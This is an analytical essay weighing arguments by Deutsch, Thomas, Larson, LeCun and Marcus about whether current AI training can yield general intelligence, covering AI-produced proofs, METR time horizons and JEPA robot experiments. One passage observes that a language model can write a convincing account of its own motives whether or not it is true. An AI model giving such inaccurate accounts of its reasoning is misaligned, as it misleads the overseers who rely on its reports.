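Deutsch also argues that a good explanation must do more than survive tests. It must be hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil its account of the facts. *Book Review* gives the example of the hypothesis that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. This is testable but not worth testing, because it doesn't explain why grass would work or why the dose is one kilogram rather than two.

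Popper says little about where guesses come from. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) he left the invention of theories to psychology and dealt only with how people test them. But an engineer most needs to know how theories are invented. Deutsch concedes in the Oxford Martin School version of *Creative blocks* that clearing away the field's misconceptions "will not, by itself, provide the answer". Even if Popper is right about everything, Deutsch has only described what the missing theory would have to explain.

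### Choosing among ideas and creating them

Bayesian updating is the standard mathematical account of learning from evidence. It starts with a list of hypotheses, each with a probability. When evidence E arrives, the probability of each hypothesis H becomes

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E),

so hypotheses that predicted the evidence gain at the expense of those that did not. A hypothesis that is missing from the list has no P(H) and cannot gain anything.

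Deutsch objects that updating can only adjust guesses or choose among them after someone has made them. He imagines prehistoric people watching an elder cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. To copy this usefully, they have to guess what the elder is trying to achieve and how each action helps. Updating could favour "he is making fire" over "he is making a toy", say, but only after someone has thought of fire as an explanation.

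Popper and David Miller went further in 1983 and argued that evidence never supports the part of a theory that goes beyond it. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, gives the argument in this form, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

P(H|E) − P(H) = P(H∧E)P(¬E)/P(E) − P(H∧¬E).

Thomas reads the positive term as support for the part of H that E already entails, and the negative term as the effect on the rest of H, whose probability E can only lower. On this reading, a theory would become more probable only because part of it had been checked, and the evidence would not support the unchecked parts.

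An example with two swans tests this. Let H be "both swans are white" and E be "the first swan is white". If the colours are independent, with even odds for each, seeing a white first swan raises the probability of H from 1/4 to 1/2. The second swan is as likely to be black as before, so here Popper and Miller are right. But suppose the swans always match, with even odds that both are white or both are black. Seeing a white first swan now raises the probability of H from 1/2 to 1, and the second swan is certain to be white. The negative term is zero in both cases, so under the formula the whole gain comes from what E entails, although in the matching case the evidence plainly bears on the unseen swan.

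The formula therefore does not show that evidence never supports a generalisation, at least in the ordinary sense of "supports". But Deutsch's simpler objection still holds, because the support came from the assumption that the swans match, and somebody had to think of that assumption before any updating could start.

One way around this problem is to start with a complete list of hypotheses. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, considers every computable hypothesis and so never needs to invent one, but it needs unlimited computation. Deutsch himself describes the pursuit of understanding as a search through a space of ideas far too large to cover exhaustively. Any real system therefore has to find good candidates early. A network could learn to do this by favouring the kinds of ideas that have worked before. Deutsch would answer that the best explanations, such as general relativity, were unlike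 anything that had worked before, and that people revise what they are looking for as they search.

### The jump to universality

Deutsch does not expect progress towards AGI to be gradual, with each generation of systems a little more creative than the last. Eliason's notes on *The Beginning of Infinity* include Deutsch's definition of the "jump to universality" as the tendency of gradually improving systems to gain a great deal of functionality suddenly and become universal in some domain.

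In number systems, for example, a system with a separate symbol for each large value always has a highest symbol, and people have to go back to tallying beyond it. Adding another symbol only raises the limit. A rule that makes a digit's value depend on its position removes the limit, so ten symbols can express any whole number. Alphabets did much the same for writing, because they can spell new words with existing letters, whereas a script with one picture per word needs a new picture for each new word.

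Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is universal in the same way. A mind that has it can in principle understand anything that any other mind can, given enough time and memory. He therefore sees adding abilities to an AI one at a time as like adding symbols to an old number system. In *Creative blocks* he compares expecting this approach to produce AGI to expecting skyscrapers to fly if people build them tall enough. He said more directly, in a talk summarised by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

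An all-or-nothing ability is hard to reconcile with how much people differ in what they can explain. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer raised this with Deutsch, citing a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans fell into the lowest literacy level and could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* suggests a reply. In it, Deutsch holds that early humans had the full capacity for creative thought, but that their cultures trained them out of using it, and hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis followed.

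But if, as that reply holds, a whole species could be creative and still produce almost nothing new for thousands of centuries, then a machine's failure to produce new explanations is poor evidence that it lacks creativity. Deutsch therefore has to base his verdict on how the machine works.

Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* takes nearly the opposite view of how AGI begins. It says the start is very hard to date and suggests that one could make a principled case for the 1940s, when the first cybernetic models learned to predict sequences, though they could do very little at first. If that is right, AGI has been developing gradually for eighty years rather than waiting on a sudden jump.

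Even if Deutsch is right about the jump to universality, it does not show that a theory of creativity must come first. By his own definition, the jump happens to gradually improving systems, so people who are only making small improvements can bring it about without understanding universality beforehand. Whoever devised the first alphabet presumably wanted an easier way to write and had no theory of universal scripts. Someone trying to make a better chatbot could stumble on creativity in the same way.

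### A version in the language of machine learning

Thomas restates Deutsch's diagnosis for machine-learning researchers. He argues that a lack of theory is holding AGI back, and that more data and larger models will not supply the missing theory. He defines an AGI as a non-biological system that can create and improve explanatory knowledge without bound.

His argument relies on the concept of a hypothesis space, the set of all hypotheses a system could ever adopt. A language model's architecture, vocabulary and maximum input length fix a family of possible models, one for each setting of the weights. Training adjusts the weights but never changes the family. Some errors are therefore "unreachable", because the system cannot express the idea that would correct them. Only engineers can enlarge the space, for instance by changing the architecture or adding an external memory.

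This family may be less confining than Thomas suggests. A laptop's processor has a fixed set of instructions, but by Deutsch's own universality argument it can run any program that fits in its memory. A network that can write out intermediate steps and run code may likewise be able to express ideas its designers never provided for. People invented calculus even though the human brain has kept the same basic design since prehistory.

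Thomas has a better argument about causes. Suppose two lamps, A and B, are each on half the time and always match. A may control B, B may control A, or a timer may control both. Someone who only watches the lamps sees the same thing in all three cases, so however long she watches, she cannot work out what would happen if she forced A on by hand. B would certainly be on if A controls it, but would otherwise have only an even chance of being on. Updating changes how much weight she gives to each hypothesis, but something else has to supply the idea of intervening.

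The result about observation is standard in the mathematics of causation, but present AI systems learn from more than observation. Their training text includes reports of experiments and statements about what causes what, and in reinforcement learning they act and receive the results.

Thomas also argues that a chatbot can seem to create knowledge when, in his view, it does not, because the person asking the questions supplies the conjectures, spots the mistakes, and keeps and quotes the conversations that went well. He calls this "borrowed intelligence". It is a useful warning about any impressive transcript, and it suggests that a fair test would look at what the system does without the person.

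Thomas proposes an alternative called Causal Mechanics, a research programme for systems that can revise their own hypothesis spaces. Under its principles, a system must be able to change one causal mechanism without disturbing the others, mechanisms must be separable from whatever produces their inputs, and analogies must keep their structure when the system carries them into a new domain. Thomas offers definitions, propositions and proposed diagnostics, and leaves the modelling to a second part. He says he is not proposing an explanatory theory of AGI. The paper gives a more precise version of the claim that a theory is missing, but does not test it.

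### Larson's more sceptical conclusion

Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, reaches a similar diagnosis in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but he draws on a different philosopher, Charles Sanders Peirce, who divided inference into deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction derives what the premises guarantee, and induction generalises from cases. Abduction starts from a surprising fact and infers a possible explanation, as when someone sees a wet street and supposes that it has rained.

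Larson argues that symbolic AI mechanised deduction and machine learning mechanises induction, but that nobody has a theory of abduction and no combination of deduction and induction will produce one. He thinks general intelligence depends on abduction because people use it constantly, even to follow an ordinary conversation.

Peirce's abduction is close to what Deutsch calls conjecture. Larson and Deutsch agree that AGI needs a new idea, but Deutsch thinks the answer "cannot be all that difficult", while Larson sees no reason to presume that anyone is about to find it. Larson does not claim to prove AGI impossible. The myth in his title is the belief that AGI is inevitable and that present work is already on the way there.

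Larson's caution seems better founded than Deutsch's optimism. Deutsch relies on the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, but that difference works only in combination with everything else in a chimpanzee's brain, which nobody knows how to build either.

Larson's case against machine learning is less secure. He calls it inductive, which describes how training adjusts the weights, but the finished network could still perform abduction when someone asks it why the street is wet.

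### Creativity without a theory of creativity

Creativity has arisen at least once without anyone understanding it. Evolution produced human minds by varying genes and keeping the ones that spread, so understanding creativity is not strictly necessary for producing it.

Deutsch considers this in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, where he asks whether people could get AGIs to evolve from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual environment. His main objection is moral, since nobody knows how to do this without causing vast suffering. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he also warns that a program meant to imitate evolution may create no knowledge, because the programmer may have put all the knowledge in beforehand. Neither objection shows that the method would fail.

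Deutsch's account of how creativity evolved makes his position harder to defend. He thinks evolution favoured people who could preserve their culture by imitating complex behaviour. To imitate behaviour that was both new and complex, they had to guess what it was for, so minds that were good at imitation could also create explanations. He denies that evolution favoured innovation, because hardly anyone innovated for hundreds of thousands of years.

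Pretraining also rewards imitation. A network would better predict the next words of a physics lecture, or of a quarrel, if it could work out what the speaker was trying to achieve. If pressure to imitate once produced creativity as a by-product, Deutsch needs to explain why it could not do so again.

Deutsch might draw a comparison with apes. Following the psychologist Richard Byrne, he holds that apes copy one another's actions without understanding their purpose, using inborn tricks that work only for fairly simple behaviour. Perhaps language models do something similar on an enormous scale, with trillions of words making up for a lack of understanding, whereas a child has to guess from far fewer examples. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it concerns what happens inside trained networks, so studying Popper's philosophy can't settle it.

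### New proofs from trained systems

Deutsch says that programmers will have to give up "defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it". Every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948, he writes, has come from confining the search more tightly to moves that lead to a fixed goal. But an AGI could decide in mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. And a programmer couldn't specify new explanations of dark matter by listing the acceptable ones, because that would require already knowing them.

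However, a test can be described without listing the answers that pass it. A program that checks multiplication can confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051, even though nobody programmed those factors into it. The proof assistant Lean can check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. If a trained system produces attempted proofs, discards the ones that fail and tries again, it is in effect guessing and criticising, even though the standard of criticism is fixed.

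Trained systems produced a good deal of new mathematics in 2026, but the collapse of an earlier claim is reason for some caution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, the model had found ten existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website listing the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems in First Proof, a research-level challenge from specialists. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

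In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which proposes a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A disproof must show that some arrangements exceed this limit. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the result has already inspired further work.

OpenAI released the ten results on 1 August, describing each as resolving a long-standing problem or making substantial progress on it. Quartz (2026) reports that the problems had been open for at least ten years, and that OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript along with Lean files that contain no unproved steps. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a version of its Astra model found the arguments, people prepared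 the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the reasoning in these ten results, and anyone can download the files and repeat the check. Lean cannot verify that each formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, so a human reader has to. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had the model attempt without success.

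Other results are less certain. OpenAI's later batch of several hundred manuscripts, which Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI outputs, has Lean proofs for many of the papers, and the rest need human referees. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions reported advances from Anthropic and Google as well. In November, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. This would be by far the most famous result on the list, but a news article covering ten days of announcements is not enough to establish it. Mathematicians need to examine both the proof and the statement it proves.

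Physics has no equivalent of Lean, but Kagan-Kans (2026) describes a way to test models there in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues collected real, unpublished findings, so that no model could have memorised them. Each problem takes a leading physicist about a day. In preliminary results in September, leading models solved about 60 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90 per cent of the full set.

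The ten August results refute one step in Deutsch's argument, if he means it to cover all new knowledge. The standard for a valid proof did not contain the arguments that met it, and OpenAI says its staff did not supply them. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch tests for a genuine AI by asking whether the designer or the program created the knowledge in the program's output. For these theorems, the natural answer is the program, working from a vast stock of human mathematics. Thomas's point about borrowed intelligence explains less here than it does for a chat transcript, because people were involved mainly in choosing the problems before the search and writing up the successes afterwards.

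Deutsch can still point to the difference between a proof and an explanation. A proof is either valid or not, but Popper held that there is no criterion of truth for explanations, so no programmer can write a checker for them. VentureBeat, though enthusiastic, also says that human researchers still choose the problems, supply the initial strategies and have to interpret the results. These gaps are real, but much narrower than Deutsch's claim of "no progress whatever" in the first sixty years of AGI research would suggest.

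### What would count against Deutsch

Deutsch has discussed a case that would close both gaps. Altman asked him to imagine that a future GPT-8 had worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum theory. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates the conversation to 24 September 2025. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity* quotes Altman as adding that the model could also tell the story of how it did so, including what problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on them, even though the result "still just looked like a language model output". The Decoder reports that Deutsch would find this convincing evidence of general intelligence.

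Deutsch can treat a system's story about its motives as evidence of how the system works and still deny that there can be a behavioural test. He argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that the same joke from a program can be evidence for or against thinking, depending on the best explanation of how the program came to produce it. A language model can write a convincing story about its motives whether or not the story is true, so someone would have to check it against records of what the system did and what its developers had asked it to do.

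Nothing has yet met Altman's condition. VentureBeat includes a framework for quantum gravity among November's results, but only as a candidate. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, objects to describing physics as the next subject AI will solve after mathematics. A theory of gravity can be free of logical errors and still be false, so physicists have to test it against observations, which may be very hard to make.

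Suppose that, before anyone has a theory of creativity, a network trained by present methods finds a flaw in an accepted theory without prompting. It proposes a hard-to-vary explanation that makes a surprising prediction, and experimenters confirm the prediction. The records show that the network chose the problem, changed its aims along the way, and was not given the idea by anyone. Deutsch would then be wrong that training cannot produce an AGI and that a philosophical advance has to come first. Popper could still be right about knowledge, because the network might have succeeded by guessing and criticising.

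Deutsch would also have to take a less spectacular discovery seriously. Researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks might find a process that generates candidate explanations, looks for faults in them and revises its own standards. Because Deutsch holds that whether a program thinks depends on the explanation of how it works, this finding would matter even if the network had never discovered anything important. On his principles, he can reasonably dismiss higher benchmark scores, but for the same reason he cannot treat low scores, or another decade without an AGI, as strong evidence that he is right.

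## The argument that language models lack a model of the world

Yann LeCun's case against language models is easier to test than Deutsch's, because it concerns what the models can and cannot do. LeCun developed the convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images, in the late 1980s. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion to build something other than language models. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a talk in which he said that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, because they do not understand the physical world. As evidence, he pointed out that nobody has built a domestic robot, a car that can drive itself anywhere, or a machine that can do what a house cat does.

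He thinks language models lack a world model, which would let a system predict the results of its actions. He argues that text contains too little data for a system to learn one, that errors accumulate as a language model writes, and that a system which only continues text cannot plan.

### The data a child sees

LeCun's arithmetic, as quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, starts with a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours. He takes the optic nerve to carry about one megabyte a second, so the child has received

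16,000 × 3,600 × 1,000,000 ≈ 5.8 × 10^13 bytes,

which he rounds up to 10^14. He gives the same figure for the training text of a large language model, which a person would need 400,000 years to read.

In an earlier version of the argument, LeCun concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the largest models. He assumed that two million nerve fibres each carry ten bytes a second, which gives a total of about 10^15 bytes (Le, 2025, *Model Distillation*). Since then he has cut his estimate for the eyes twentyfold and raised his estimate for the text about tenfold, so the child no longer has a lead. Other estimates for the optic nerve run from about 1 to 10 megabits a second (0.1 to 1.3 megabytes), so even his newer figure is towards the top of the range.

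The argument can hold despite this, because it depends more on the kind of data than on the amount. LeCun thinks text is too scarce and too narrow a channel to teach anyone how the world works, whereas a child learns about gravity by watching things fall, without labelled examples.

But counting bytes is a poor way to measure what a learner gets from its data, because most of each video frame repeats the one before. LeCun accepts that video is redundant and says the redundancy makes it good for learning, since it gives a network something to predict. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that the comparison should include blind and deafblind people, and also the images that frontier models train on. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of LeCun's 10^14 bytes and still develop general intelligence. They do touch things,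 move about and notice the results, so their case is evidence against the importance of vision but not of experience.

If one counts only language, a language model learns from far more data than a young child does. Frank (2023) puts a rough upper limit of 60 million on the words a child has heard by the age of five. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 8,000 times as many.

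LeCun's own research provides a further reason for doubt. V-JEPA 2, a model he helped build at Meta, was trained on more than a million hours of video. That is over 60 times as long as the four-year-old has been awake, although at much lower resolution. Yet it cannot do most of what a four-year-old can, so a shortage of video can't be the whole explanation for the gap.

### Errors that compound

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose every step has the same independent chance e of going wrong, and no later step can repair the damage. The chance that a chain of n steps succeeds is then

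P(success) = (1 − e)^n.

If e is 1 per cent, this is 37 per cent for 100 steps and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. Lokad, a software company, reports on its blog that LeCun considers this an unrecoverable flaw in the design of language models.

The formula is correct, but its assumptions do not fit language models very well, because a model can often detect and correct its mistakes. If it corrects 95 per cent of its errors, the effective error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises to about 61 per cent.

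External checks help even more. Suppose a programmer divides the 1,000 steps into ten stages of 100, with a reliable test at the end of each, and lets the model attempt each stage up to ten times. Each attempt succeeds only 37 per cent of the time, but the model has about a 90 per cent chance of completing all ten stages, and it needs fewer than three attempts per stage on average.

The error rate can also fall as models improve. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for its GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values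 for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with the overall increase.

If failures occurred at a constant rate per minute of human work, GPT-4 would have failed about 18 per cent of the time per minute and GPT-5 about 0.3 per cent, a roughly fiftyfold fall in under two and a half years. LeCun's formula may still describe how any one model does worse on longer tasks. But to show that language models can never do long tasks, he would also need a reason why e cannot keep falling, which the formula does not provide.

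METR's figures have limits. A system that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for most jobs, and METR says its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The tasks also come mainly from software and related fields, where a model can run its code, read the error message and try again, whereas a robot that drops a glass can't undo the mistake. So the measurements refute the claim that errors must overwhelm a language model on long tasks, but they provide little evidence of how it would cope where mistakes are serious and hard to detect.

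### Prediction, planning and internal models

To plan, a system must predict the result of each of several actions and choose the best. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, say that most machine-learning systems perform a fixed number of computational steps between input and output and so cannot reason or plan. They add that language models can give an illusion of reasoning but have no understanding of reality, partly because written sources are unlikely to describe every experiment that people and animals can carry out.

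The point about fixed computation is much weaker now that reasoning models spend more computation on harder problems by writing longer chains of thought. The mathematical proofs of 2026 also make it difficult to call all their reasoning an illusion. LeCun can still say that proofs are made of symbols, which he concedes language models handle well.

Experiments can test whether a language model has any internal model of what it describes. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. A separate small network could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. Learning to predict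 moves had led the model to represent the state of the board.

Such models can also be badly wrong. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a transformer on taxi routes in Manhattan. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that could not exist, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers forced it to take detours. A planner most needs a good map when something unexpected happens, so this result supports LeCun's argument about planning more than his claim that language models have no understanding at all.

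Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports an October study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero claim that a small model trained on suitable data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If the result holds up, it is evidence that the kind of data matters, but it would not show that the small model can reason about the world.

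LeCun's alternative, which he calls objective-driven AI (LeCun, 2023), is built around planning. In the design that Dawid and LeCun describe, a perception module estimates the current state of the world and an actor proposes sequences of actions. The world model predicts where each sequence would lead, and a cost module scores the predicted outcomes. The actor then looks for the sequence with the lowest cost. The design also includes a short-term memory and a "configurator" that sets up the other modules for each task.

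### How JEPA works

The world model in this design has to learn from video, and the method that works for text does not carry over easily. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may have a hundred thousand entries. A greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has about 10^157,826 possible versions, so no program can list a probability for each. If a network instead makes a single prediction, it does best by averaging the possibilities. When a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the average shows a faint ball on each side, which never happens.

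LeCun's answer is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the next scene instead of the scene itself. It works as follows:

1. Take two related parts of an input, x and y, such as the present frame of a video and the next one.
2. Pass each through an encoder, a network that turns it into a list of numbers called an encoding or embedding.
3. Have another network, the predictor, guess the encoding of y from the encoding of x. If the system is learning to act, the predictor also receives the action taken between the two frames.
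4. Measure the distance between the predicted encoding and the real one, and adjust the networks to reduce it.

The encoder determines what goes into the summary, so it can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree, and keep those that matter, such as the path of a moving car.

The danger is that it leaves out everything. An encoder that gives the same list of numbers for every image makes prediction perfect and useless. Researchers call this collapse. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives a compact version of the training objective that includes a remedy:

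Loss = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖² + λR(E).

E is the encoder, P the predictor and a the action. The first term is the prediction error. R(E) is a penalty that grows when the encodings become too alike, and λ sets its weight. Dawid and LeCun describe one such penalty, which requires each number in the encoding to vary across inputs and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information.

Preventing collapse does not ensure that the encoder keeps the right information. *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026) notes that predicting encodings does not by itself make a model ignore surface texture or recover physical quantities.

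LeCun's full proposal also gives the predictor an extra variable, z, to represent what x leaves open, such as which way the ball will roll. The system could predict several futures by changing z. This part has progressed less. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, says researchers have so far used only theory and toy experiments to study a version of JEPA that represents several possible futures.

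Other developers still predict images, and with more success than LeCun's argument would suggest. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), PAN 2 predicts changes in an internal representation, as JEPA does, but then reconstructs the video so that people can compare its predictions with what happens. Odyssey-3 generates worlds that users can explore in real time. Inc. Russia reports that Odyssey-3 averaged 63 points on a test of physical behaviour over four runs, and 66 when a selection method chose among eight videos for each problem. Both systems can generate one possible future, so neither has to average them all. LeCun's approach would still be more efficient, since a robot deciding how to pick up a cup doesn't need to predict the details of the wallpaper.

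### The robot experiments

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on robot arms in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on internet video, hiding patches of each clip and having the network predict their encodings. To prevent collapse, they took the target encodings from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights were set to a running average of the first copy's instead of being trained directly.

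They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. The recordings included failures, and the researchers trained the network without labels for the task or for which attempts had succeeded. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts how the encoding of a scene will change if the arm makes a given movement.

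To use it, the researchers show the system a photograph of the goal. The system samples many possible sequences of movements, predicts the encoding each would lead to, and keeps the sequences whose predicted encodings are closest to that of the photograph. It repeats this several times with sequences similar to the best ones. Then it makes the first movement of the best sequence, observes the scene again and makes a new plan.

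The team tested the model in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times per laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot behaviour, which they had trained further on the same robot data.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
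| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

In one of the laboratories, they also compared it with Cosmos, a model that predicts video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never completed the pick-and-place tasks. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and completed them 80 per cent of the time with the cup and 50 per cent with the box. This supports LeCun's claim about efficiency, although Assran and colleagues had adapted Cosmos for robot control themselves and believe they were the first to try.

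These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, but they come from few trials. The robot succeeded in placing the cup in 16 of 20 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. The researchers also helped the robot in the pick-and-place tasks by giving it two intermediate photographs, one of the object in its grip and one of the object near its destination, and switching from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. They had also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

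Assran and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend, because each prediction builds on the last. LeCun's argument about compounding errors therefore applies to his own architecture too. The robot corrects for this by observing the scene after every movement, much as a language model does by running its code.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) tested a larger successor that received only a picture of the final state, without the intermediate photographs. They trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. The largest model grasped objects in 67 per cent of trials, lifted them in 50 per cent, and picked them up and placed them in 27 per cent. The set-up differs from the earlier one in other ways too, but the last figure suggests how much the earlier system relied on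 the intermediate photographs to plan. A rival model that follows written instructions, π0.5, managed 53 per cent on pick-and-place and failed completely at lifting, though Zholus and colleagues say the two are not directly comparable.

LeCun and his collaborators are working on longer-range planning. *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) describes their October preprint on a hierarchy of JEPAs, in which the top level predicts furthest ahead and its predictions become goals for the level below. These goals could eventually replace the intermediate photographs.

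Another preprint, which LeCun wrote with Balestriero and Kerda Varaku, identifies a limit of world models themselves. As Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) explains, it considers a boat that an unknown current has pushed off course, and asks where the boat would have gone on a different heading in the same current. The preprint claims to prove that a model trained only on what actually happened cannot answer this, however much data it has. Roughly, the proposed method estimates the current's effect from the gap between where the model expected the boat to be and where it ended up, then applies that effect to the other heading. In four physics simulators, this raised the share of variation that the predictions explained from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent.

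AMI Labs has published much less. LeCun said in Paris that its video models already detect when something impossible happens on screen. In September its co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building, and gave no product plans or timetable, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. For now, the best evidence for LeCun's approach comes from work done at Meta.

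### Marcus and the return of symbols

Gary Marcus agrees with LeCun that language models lack reliable models of the world, but he blames the absence of explicit symbols. A symbol can act as a variable, like x in the rule "double x", which works for any number, including numbers nobody has doubled before.

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus discussed a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers. If it is trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, it copies an odd number such as 1111 as 1110, because none of its training examples ended in 1. A child who grasped the rule "copy x" would not make this mistake. Modern networks are far more capable, but Marcus thinks they have the same weakness and fail when a problem differs too much from their training data.

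His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) argued that scaling would not fix this and that researchers should combine neural networks with symbolic programs. He could point to AlphaGo, a hybrid that beat the world's best Go players by using neural networks to judge positions and a conventional search program to look ahead. In a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by a wide margin.

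The essay appeared eight months before ChatGPT, and progress has not hit the wall its title suggests. In the same year Marcus listed five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029. One was to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's translation of ten new proofs into Lean comes close, but formalising arguments that the model found itself does not show that it can formalise any published proof. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a robot that places an object correctly in 27 per cent of trials is far from able to do that.

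By 2026 Marcus was claiming that the tools and software around language models already bring symbolic AI back. The claim is partly right. When a chatbot writes a program to multiply two large numbers and reports the result, an ordinary symbolic computation does the part the network is worst at. Lean is also symbolic, and so are the tests that check whether a coding model's program works.

LeCun has been more doubtful about mixing the two. He and Dawid note that logical reasoning is not differentiable, which makes it hard to combine with deep learning. Training a network relies on knowing how a tiny change to each weight would change the error, but a logical step is either valid or not. Developers have largely avoided this problem by keeping the symbolic program outside the network. The network learns when to call the program through reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for the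 final result.

This solution makes Marcus's position more plausible but less radical. If a language model that can run code counts as neurosymbolic, he was right that hybrids would be useful, and the companies he criticised have built them without a change of paradigm, by adding tools while keeping the transformer and the training method. If he means that the network's own reasoning must work on symbols, adding tools does not show whether he is right. The mathematical results then count somewhat against him because, by OpenAI's account, Lean only checked arguments that the model had already found.

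### Whether JEPA is a new paradigm, and whether it would be enough

LeCun presents his approach as a new paradigm. Observer reports that at a conference in June 2026 he spoke of "a requirement for new paradigms" and said he hoped for a complete change in the design of intelligent systems.

The systems that researchers have tested so far resemble language models more than this suggests. V-JEPA 2 is a transformer that pretrains by predicting hidden parts of videos that people made, then trains on a narrower task. In use, it keeps its weights fixed and uses extra computation to search for an answer. Almost all of this also describes a language model.

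Its progress has also come from the familiar method of scaling up. Zholus and colleagues found that prediction error fell predictably as they used more computation, and that some abilities appeared only in large training runs. No model could push an object towards a target until training had used about 10^22 arithmetic operations. They also estimate that their models' error is close to the lowest possible with the present data and training, although training the models to predict further ahead reduced that minimum.

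JEPA does change the target of learning, from the data to an encoding of the data. *World Models* (2026), another survey, calls this a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. The change in method is real, but modest compared with the move from hand-written rules to neural networks. LeCun's complete design, with a cost module, a hierarchy of plans and a way of representing several possible futures, has a better claim to be a new paradigm, because it offers an account of what intelligence does other than continuing text. Nobody has yet built all of it and shown that it works.

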